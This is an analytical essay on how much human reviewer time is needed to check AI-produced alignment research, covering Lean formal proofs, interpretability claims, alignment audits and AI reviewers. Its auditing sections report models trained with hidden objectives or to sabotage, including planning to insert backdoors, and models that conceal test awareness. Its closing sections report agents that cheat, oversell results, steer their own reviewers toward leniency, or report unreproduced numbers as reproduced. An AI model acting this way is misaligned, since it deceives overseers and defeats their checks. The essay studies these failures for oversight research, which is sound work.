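Some alignment research consists of proofs, such as a proof that a particular training method rewards honest answers under certain assumptions. For a precisely stated theorem with a proof of up to 12 pages, a reasonable starting estimate is about 12 reviewer-hours from two or three specialists. This includes only the time to check that the proof is correct.

In First Proof, experts chose the problems, stated them carefully and already knew the answers. Abouzaid and colleagues did not test whether AI systems could produce useful definitions or conjectures, because they did not know how to measure this. In alignment theory, the value of a proof can depend heavily on its definitions. Suppose an agent proves that a trained model will be honest, and defines an honest answer as one that a judge with unlimited time would approve. The proof may be correct and still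 imply little about a model whose judges have ten minutes. A reviewer has to decide whether the definition is close enough to what people care about, which is the kind of conceptual question that Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate. First Proof's timings are no guide to how long that decision takes.

New definitions also slow down the mathematical part of the review. The contributor of problem 7 wrote that the challenge was understanding a newly defined object, and that its properties were then fairly easy to deduce. Referees of alignment theory would often have to learn new definitions before they could check anything.

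Reviewers can miss a mismatch between a definition and the method that is supposed to satisfy it. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. Its definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which allows a small chance of failure. The first human reviewers missed this error, and an AI model later found it. Theorists who study deceptive AI systems also have to define what an adversary can do, so they could easily make similar mistakes.

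The acceptance rate may also be lower in alignment theory, a young field with fewer established results for an AI system to adapt. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports Williams's comment that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. If one proof in five were sound, each sound proof would take about 60 reviewer-hours at First Proof's rate. Newer models may do better, as they did in October.

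First Proof drew on all of mathematics to find three specialists for each problem. A developer's pool of alignment theorists would be much smaller, and the same people would also have to state the problems and choose the definitions.

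## AI-written proofs checked by computer

First Proof's referees spent about 12 hours on each AI-written solution. A computer can check a formal proof in their place, but people still have to decide whether the proof answers their question.

Programs for writing and checking formal proofs are called proof assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean for AI-written mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

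To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first defines a number *n* as even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. They then state the theorem that if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*. They write *m* as 2*a* and *n* as 2*b*, and give *a* + *b* as the *k* for *m* + *n*. The last step is to show that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which follows from a law already in Lean's library.

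Authors rarely write out every step. They use tactics, small programs that fill in routine reasoning, and Lean expands the result into a complete record of the inferences. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each inference follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of rules. In the example, it puts *a* and *b* into the library's law and confirms that the result matches the equation. A faulty tactic cannot make a bad proof pass, because the kernel would reject the resulting record.

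The kernel would also reject the vague steps and false citations that slowed First Proof's referees. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that with the kernel's yes-or-no verdict, people don't have to trust the model, but they still have to check the formal statement.

### Axioms, definitions and statements

Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. An author can add others, and a single contradictory axiom makes it possible to prove anything. Lean also has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. A reviewer can find both problems in minutes with a built-in command that lists everything a theorem assumes.

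A tool called Comparator automates this check. The reviewer puts the theorem in one file and lists the permitted axioms, and the AI system supplies its proof in a second file. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, an online catalogue of Lean software, Comparator guarantees that the proof proves the reviewer's theorem, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Among other conditions, this guarantee requires that the kernel be correct and that the AI's file be unable to escape the restricted environment in which it runs. Checking the proof with a second, independent kernel can reduce the reliance on the first.

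Comparator cannot detect that the reviewer's file contains the wrong theorem. Suppose a shop wants to prove that its software never charges a negative price, and an agent submits this:

```
theorem price_not_negative (price discount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ price - discount := Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof is correct, and Lean accepts it. But `Nat` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, so 5 − 8 = 0. If the shop's software uses ordinary integers, a discount of 8 on an item that costs 5 gives a price of −3. Replacing `Nat` with `Int`, Lean's name for the integers, would make the theorem false, and the kernel would reject any proof of it. A reviewer who read only the theorem's name would miss the problem.

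This mistake is easy to find in two lines, but a research theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake. Even so, there is much less to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a set of results that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026 with a list of the main formal statements, so someone checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. If each statement took two hours, including its definitions, the check would take 24 hours. Refereeing 249 pages would take more than 370 hours at an hour and a half per page, the rate implied by 12 hours for an eight-page proof.

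### The Unique Games proof

In a unique game, a player gives each of many points one of a fixed number of colours. Each constraint links two points, and the colour of one determines the only acceptable colour for the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even very rough solutions are hard to find. The conjecture implies, for instance, that with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell games in which a player could satisfy 99% of the constraints from games in which no player could satisfy more than 1%. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

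An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and the company released the proof with a Lean version on 6 October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 groups of results in the release. The Lean version of the proof fills 475 files and includes proofs of earlier theorems that the argument needs, such as the PCP theorem, a central result about the difficulty of approximation. A reviewer therefore does not have to rely on the published proofs of those theorems.

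The reviewer has to read the formal statement closely. In the version listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), the theorem gives a fast procedure for turning any instance of 3SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-hard, into a unique game. A player can satisfy nearly all of the game's constraints if the original problem has a solution, and at most a few if it doesn't.

The theorem would be trivial without the word "fast", because a procedure with no time limit could solve the 3SAT problem by trying every possibility and then output a simple game of the right kind. A reviewer therefore has to find the formal definition of a fast procedure and confirm that it imposes the usual limit. They also have to confirm that the number of colours stays fixed as the games get larger, since the theorem would otherwise be weaker.

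No one seems to have published how many people confirmed the statement or how long they took. An AI system that read the statement for Xie's survey judged that it expressed the full conjecture. But Xie did not run the Lean code, and OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked".

Suppose two specialists who knew Lean each spent a working day checking the statement, 16 hours in total. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reports in *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) that Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related problems for seven years. Minzer and two students had proved a weaker result shortly before OpenAI's release. Even one day a week for seven years comes to about 2,500 hours, so the checking ratio would be below 0.01. This ratio covers only checking whether the theorem is true.

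Other formal proofs in the release may take longer to match to their papers. Xie notes that the proof of L = BPL, a theorem about computing with very little memory, uses obfuscated names, so a reviewer would have to work out what each definition means. The Lean statement for a counterexample to one of Kaplansky's conjectures in algebra omits one of the paper's conclusions. A reader who knew only that the paper came with a Lean proof might assume the computer had checked everything in it.

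### Understanding the argument

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what a key component of the proof did, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

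Twelve days after the release, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reported that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and received one. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four researchers invited other mathematicians to help rewrite the papers. There appears to be no record of how long any expert took to understand the whole Unique Games argument.

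An AI's Lean code may differ from the written proof it was asked to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The proof factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the written proof was sound.

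Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For example, one bound in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They say that the Lean proof does not establish the stronger bound, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Written proofs by AI do contain errors, however. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held.

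A developer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can ignore differences between the written argument and the Lean code. The differences matter if the developer wants to adapt the proof. Suppose a theorem assumes that a model gives the same answer every time, and the team's model does not. Someone has to find out where the proof uses that assumption and whether a weaker one would do. If they rely on a written argument that differs from the Lean code, they may look at the wrong step.

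Some mathematicians think checking a proof by computer leaves out too much. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge after people have read, criticised and reused its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's release industrial pollution and expect it to overwhelm people's limited attention. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers his belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the results himself.

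Their concern about attention applies most clearly to results without formal proofs, which nobody can trust without reading. When a sound formal proof exists, people can use the theorem before reading the proof. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme case. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes it as a four-page note with 17 million lines of Lean. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that a written draft was 250,000 pages long and that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who produced the proof with Claude, thought it inappropriate to publish.

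### The Kepler conjecture

Formal proofs used to take so much labour that they could not have saved reviewers any time. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the calculations.

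Hales then began a project in 2003 to write a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. The project finished in 2014, and the resulting paper, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), has 22 authors. At 1,800 hours a year, his estimate comes to 36,000 hours, or 3,000 times the 12 hours that First Proof's referees spent on a solution.

AI systems now formalise proofs in days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, writing about 13 million lines of code. By November, they could do it in 30 hours. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

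People still had to judge whether these formalisations were faithful. Independent experts were satisfied with Anthropic's and Axiom's, but a May paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors.

### Alignment claims that a computer could check

Some theorems about oversight are good candidates for formal proof. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, so that the judge has less to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent, while the judge examines only a small part of the argument. Google DeepMind has published a Lean proof of a version of this result.

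In that version, the judge answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability, and small changes in these probabilities must have only a small effect on the final answer. A computer can confirm that the theorem follows from these assumptions, but not that people judge this way. A real judge may get tired, or give a different answer after hearing a persuasive speech. Researchers would have to study real judges to find out how much this matters, and the proof would not shorten that work.

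Guarantees about code are another candidate for computer-checked proof. A developer might want to prove that an agent cannot send data over the network without the monitoring system recording it. Programmers can define "send" and "record" precisely in terms of what the software does. The proof would still assume that the hardware works as described and that the agent has no other way to get data out, such as persuading an employee to copy a file.

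Researchers can also prove properties of small neural networks. A network is a long calculation, so a claim such as "changing any pixel by less than 1% never changes the label on this image" has an exact meaning. The network described in the proof can still differ slightly from the one that runs. Ordinary computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the real network. The claim also covers only one image, and proving it doesn't show that the label is correct.

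### "This model will not deceive its users"

A developer would much rather prove that a model will not deceive its users. The obvious way to state this formally is that for every input *x* in a set *X*, the model's answer to *x* is not deceptive. The model can be specified formally because it is a calculation with known numbers, but *X* and "deceptive" are hard to define.

If a theorem about whether a model is deceptive defines "deceptive" as "false", the definition includes honest mistakes and leaves out misleading truths. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that all remaining tests pass has stated nothing false. If "deceptive" means "contrary to what the model believes", someone has to define belief in terms of the numbers inside the network, and researchers have no agreed way to do this. If it means "an answer that a certain judge would reject", the theorem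 doesn't rule out deception that the judge misses.

Choosing *X* is also difficult. If it includes every possible text, the claim is probably false for any current model, because some strange input is likely to produce a deceptive answer. If it includes only typical conversations, the developer has to describe in advance what users will ask, and the model may receive quite different inputs after release. Even if people agreed on both definitions, nobody would know how to prove such a claim about a network with billions of parameters.

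To state a theorem formally, an author must define terms such as "deception" explicitly. Reviewers can then see exactly which definition the theorem uses, whereas an informal argument may shift between several. Reviewers still have to decide whether that definition is good enough.

Formal proof can save only some of the reviewers' time, because they must still judge whether a proof's assumptions fit a real system. Suppose refereeing a written proof in alignment theory takes 12 hours, and judging its assumptions takes another 10. Ten reviewers with a combined 300 hours a week could review about 14 results a week. If the proofs were formal, and confirming each statement took 2 hours, they could review 25, and would spend most of their time judging assumptions.

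Reviewers could save more time by judging the statements before agents try to prove them. If they decide a definition of honesty is too weak to be useful, the agents need not start. If they approve it, Comparator can check any number of attempted proofs against the same file with almost no human time. An agent that fails to prove the approved statement may propose an extra assumption that makes the proof work, and the reviewers would have to judge that assumption too.

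## Claims about what happens inside a model

Defining deception by what a model believes would depend on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas, rhyme or refusal, and call each pattern a feature. A typical claim is that a certain feature causes a certain behaviour.

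AI agents can produce large numbers of claims about what happens inside a model. Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a real model, so a program cannot simply mark the claims right or wrong. A reviewer has to test them on the model.

### Testing an explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains why Claude sometimes invents facts. By default, Claude declines to answer questions. A feature for familiar people and things switches this off, so Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not about an unknown person named Michael Batkin.

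A reviewer can first check whether the explanation predicts what happens with new inputs. The feature should be active for other famous names and inactive for other unknown ones. But a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the reviewer can next change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated features of this kind, Claude consistently said that Michael Batkin plays chess.

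The reviewer also has to consider simpler explanations. The feature might respond to any name Claude has often seen, whether or not Claude has other information about the person. Anthropic found that the feature can be active when Claude recognises a name but has no other information, and Claude may then make up an answer. The label "Claude knows the answer" would be wrong in these cases, even though it fits Michael Jordan.

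Even a simple behaviour can have several plausible explanations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but got only 48.1% right when researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. Guessing would give about 50%, so the score alone does not show whether the model was guessing, withholding answers it knew, or treating the wrong answers as correct.

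The researchers tested several explanations and traced the errors to a refusal feature that kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing this feature raised the number of correct answers from 62 to 120 out of 129, or 93%. That is strong evidence that the feature matters, though nine answers were still wrong. A reviewer would also want to know whether suppressing other features has a similar effect, and whether the result holds for other questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

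### A few hours for a short prompt

In circuit tracing, researchers link features to show how a model gets from a prompt to its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas and then for Austin. They replaced the Texas features with those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". In another case, they set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes, but found a feature for "rabbit" active before Claude began the line ending in that word. When they suppressed the feature, the line ended in "habit" instead.

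In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took "a few hours of human effort", even for a prompt of only tens of words. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it showed might have come from the tools rather than the model.

If "a few hours" means three and a claim covers 20 short prompts, understanding all the circuits would take 60 hours. If a 30-word prompt took three hours and the effort grew in proportion to length, 3,000 words of a model's reasoning would take 300 hours. Anthropic expected to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to study texts of that length.

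Asking the model how it works is much quicker but can give the wrong answer. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the total and the other finding the last digit. When someone asks how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. It also sometimes claims to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers can find no trace of a calculation.

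### Searching for a hidden objective

Also in 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a model's goal. They trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It tended not to admit this goal when asked. Four teams of researchers who had not been told the goal then searched for it, and three found it. Such a search can therefore succeed, but four teams are too few to estimate how often, since three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

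The exercise is hard to repeat with people because a team that knows the answer cannot take part again. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a related test, in which safety researchers would receive faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, and try to find the flaws. Its author considers the exercise by Marks and colleagues the closest attempt so far, but now thinks the proposed test mostly would not work in its current form. So it is hard to say how often a qualified reviewer would accept a false claim about a model's internals.

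AI agents can repeat the exercise as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents may succeed less often on other models, because the researchers had used this same exercise to develop the agents.

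In a later experiment, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless models for comparison. An AI agent tested the models in about 2,100 simulated conversations. One experienced researcher then had two hours to read the agent's reports and identify the saboteurs. The researcher classified all five models correctly, spending an average of at most 24 minutes on each.

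The agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations usually mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence got lost among thousands of other summaries. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The two hours were not enough to find everything. The researcher missed that one of the models, when given the words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

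A model that hides its aims would probably take more than twenty-four minutes to check. The sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment, and one wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning. The researcher also only had to judge the models' behaviour, not explain which internal mechanism caused it.

### AI investigators with access to a model's internals

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested AI investigators on models that did have such training. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess.

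The investigator, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens (about 19,000 words) while examining a model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, nearly 12,000 times in all. An AI classifier compared the guesses with the known answers, so people did not have to judge each attempt.

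The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most successful tool, in which a second AI system wrote many varied openings for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read or altered activations were less reliable. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of these models future systems will resemble.

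Changing a model's internals can mislead an investigator. One of the tools pushes the activations towards a pattern associated with honest answers. The altered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The investigator wasted time on false leads, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The intervention had changed the models' behaviour, but the confessions were not evidence of how the original models would behave.

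At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the investigator's writing cost about 13 cents per attempt, not counting the text it read. Checking its guesses on a model whose hidden behaviour nobody knew would cost much more. If a reviewer spent an hour on each of the ten guesses, one attempt would take ten reviewer-hours. The reviewer would spend about 17 hours per behaviour found with the best tool, and about 28 with chat alone.

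Sheshadri and colleagues think that making the right guess is hard but checking whether the evidence supports it is easy. They have a point about behaviours that appear in a model's answers. Someone who suspects a model favours Anthropic's researchers can claim to work for several different companies and compare the replies, which may take far less than an hour. But the comparison would not show which feature causes the favouritism, or rule out other hidden behaviours.

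Researchers can make some claims about a model's internals easier to check by using them to build something that a program can score. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons, the individual units of a network, to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple search program chose the neurons, partly from automatically generated descriptions of what each one responds to. The chosen neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

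Once labelled examples exist, a test of whether a neuron responds to harmful text is quick to repeat and needs little human time. Passing the test would not show that the description of the neuron is complete, because a neuron that responds to angry language might also pass if most of the harmful examples were angry.

### Translating activations into text

Until recently, a trained researcher had to interpret the output of most interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that produces ordinary sentences. One copy of a model receives an activation and describes it in words. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Researchers train the two copies together, rewarding them when the reconstruction is close to the original.

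The tool can reveal things that a model does not write down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that it had recognised the test, although it never said so. On a popular coding benchmark the figure was 26%, compared with under 1% in real conversations with users. Anthropic also gave the tool to an AI auditor investigating a model with a hidden motivation. The auditor, which had no access to the data that had implanted the motivation, identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other interpretability tools.

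But the descriptions can be wrong. One said that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by reading the text, but has nothing similar to check when a description says that the model was planning to avoid detection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. It rewards descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct the activation, even if a person would misunderstand them.

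Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm important findings in other ways. Reading 1,000 descriptions of 150 words each takes ten hours at 250 words per minute, and confirming the findings takes additional time. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation.

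### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving practical. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

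Part of the reason is that developers may be losing an easier way to check models. They often look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehaved in recent incidents, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside them at the time.

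Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An occasional false description does limited harm if it only prompts someone to investigate. But if a developer relied mainly on these monitors, a description that left out a dangerous plan might mean that nobody investigated.

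*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that people can already understand most neurons in modern models. Preliminary audits of one language model suggest that about 90% of its neurons have one main job in each direction of their activity, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study networks directly, without first training a second model to separate their features. But the percentages depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count and on what a person regards as one job.

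### Why a convincing explanation can be expensive to confirm

Cammarata's own work shows how long a plausible explanation can last. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and the finding helped persuade much of the field. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. The circuit was the only example of its kind they had seen.

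Automatic labels can fail in a similar way. One tool indicated that a neuron for the Titanic also had apparently unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word, which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding words.

Suppose an agent labels 1,000 neurons and gives a few example passages for each. A reviewer could read each label and its examples in a minute, or all of them in about 17 hours, and would probably find most of the labels convincing because the agent chose examples that fit. If it took two hours to try each label on new text, alter the neuron and test a rival explanation, testing all the labels would take 2,000 hours. The reviewer could instead test a random sample of 50 in 100 hours. If 45 held up, about 90% of all the labels would probably be right, but the reviewer would not know which of the other 950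 were wrong.

The table compares these times with the estimates for Anthropic's August experiment, where programs scored the agents' training methods.

| What a person checks | Time per item | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A training method scored on benchmarks | About 3 minutes | Estimated time spent choosing benchmarks, divided among 1,601 methods |
| Whether a model is an overt saboteur | At most 24 minutes | Two hours for five models, with an AI agent's reports |
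| A neuron's label | 2 hours | Assumed |
| A circuit for one short prompt | A few hours | Anthropic's statement of March 2025 |
| A mechanism across 20 short prompts | 60 hours | Assuming 3 hours per circuit |

At three hours, understanding a single circuit takes about 60 times as long as checking a scored method. The gap would be smaller if the three minutes per scored method included time spent studying the winning methods. Still, a team can use the same benchmark for hundreds of methods, whereas understanding one circuit may save little time on the next.

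The gap could narrow if agents ran the routine checks. Researchers could design one set of tests for all 1,000 labels. A program would measure whether each label predicts its neuron's activity on unseen text and whether altering the neuron has the predicted effect. Reviewers could then spend their two hours only on labels that passed and that a safety decision depended on. For a label such as "intends to deceive", they would still have to find out whether the neuron responds to the model's own intentions or to any text about deception.

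## Using AI to do the checking

If AI reviewers did most of the checking and people looked only at the doubtful cases, people would spend far less time on each result. This would only be worthwhile if the AI reviewers found the errors that matter. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in social science that measured both time and errors. In the trial, 103 teams checked published papers without AI, with help from ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT in charge.

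### The reproducibility trial

The trial took place at seven events between February and November 2024, so the teams that used AI had GPT-4 and later GPT-4o. The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams of about three. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, the code or the data themselves.

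Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a paper, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of its conclusions. The organisers had already reproduced all the results, so a team that failed could not blame the paper. They also knew of errors in the code that nobody had yet made public.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
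| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Person-hours, if the whole team worked throughout | about 3.8 | about 4.1 | about 8.8 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The times cover only the teams that succeeded, so they understate how long AI-led checking takes, since most AI-led teams failed. AI assistance saved no measurable time, and AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims) as teams working without AI. The differences in the number of minor errors found could be due to chance.

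There is only weak evidence that the AI-assisted teams relied too much on ChatGPT. In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors. In the published version, which has revised error counts, those teams found fewer, and the difference is not statistically significant. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found far more major errors than any other group, but this result may depend on a handful of papers, because Stata users and R users checked different ones.

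People were not very good at finding errors either. On average, a team missed 85% of the errors the organisers knew about, and AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams. A developer that insists on human review should not assume its reviewers will find most of the mistakes in a day.

### What newer models have changed

The 37% success rate is out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced all the selected results in 78% of the papers without human help. OpenAI's Codex did so in only 36%, so success depends heavily on the agent. The papers were also easier than average, because the study used only results that had come out identically three times, plus a few that couldn't be reproduced because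 data was missing.

Agents now save time as well. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five people made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, 25 with an agent running GPT-5.4 and 25 without. The attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long. Five of them reached the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, the agent did all the work once a person had started it. That person could have done something else while it ran, so reviewers may save much more than half their time. However, the five people were among the study's authors, and nobody independently confirmed that their reproductions were correct.

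AI could save more time when people would otherwise have to write the analysis themselves. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a team spent about 45 hours replicating one sociology paper by hand, and an AI system replicated it about as well.

These newer studies mostly concern reproduction, which is not the same as finding errors. If a program drops half the data by mistake, rerunning it gives the same wrong number. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) provides better evidence on errors. In that study, AI reviewers found code that ran normally but calculated the wrong thing, such as an analysis that used simulated data instead of the real data. Human reviewers had missed these problems, and the problems found by the two groups overlapped little. A developer might therefore catch more errors by using both, even if neither is better overall.

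An AI reviewer may also agree too readily with the work it checks. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised all ten when it had only the research files. When it could also read the paper, it recognised only 63%, and otherwise tended to report the published number as if it had reproduced it.

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data from published studies. On the 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the AI reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the people. This doesn't mean that the AI was more accurate, because it was instructed to test the original claim while the people could choose their own approach, and some of the original conclusions may have been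 wrong. The AI's effect sizes were moderately correlated with the published ones but hardly at all with those from the human reanalyses.

A developer can reduce this problem by hiding the reported result from the AI reviewer. The reviewer would run the experiment from the code and data, and a program would then compare its answer with the agent's. This works for a number such as an accuracy score, but not for an argument about what the number implies.

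### When reviewers believe the write-up

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described how AI reviewers go wrong, based mainly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks. Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model is a useful reviewer in fairly simple cases if it is told to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work. These reviewers often noticed that an agent was greatly overselling its results.

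AI reviewers were less reliable when the agent's write-up was misleading, and some write-ups convinced them that an agent had succeeded when it had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions described the exact kind of cheating the agent had used, though reviewers missed cheating much more often without such instructions. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews.

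A good review can therefore be a poor sign of progress, since agents that cheat may appear to accomplish more while accomplishing less. Greenblatt once had several agents work separately on raising a score, then asked another agent to compare and combine their methods. That agent did not clearly mention that one method was blatant cheating, although it said so immediately when asked. By then, Greenblatt had wasted time improving the combined method.

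These are one researcher's observations, and newer models may behave better. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that these specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where experts disagree and a quick human check is not enough. In the meantime, people can write the reviewer's instructions themselves, ask directly about cheating, and have the reviewer examine the code and raw results before it reads the agent's account of them.

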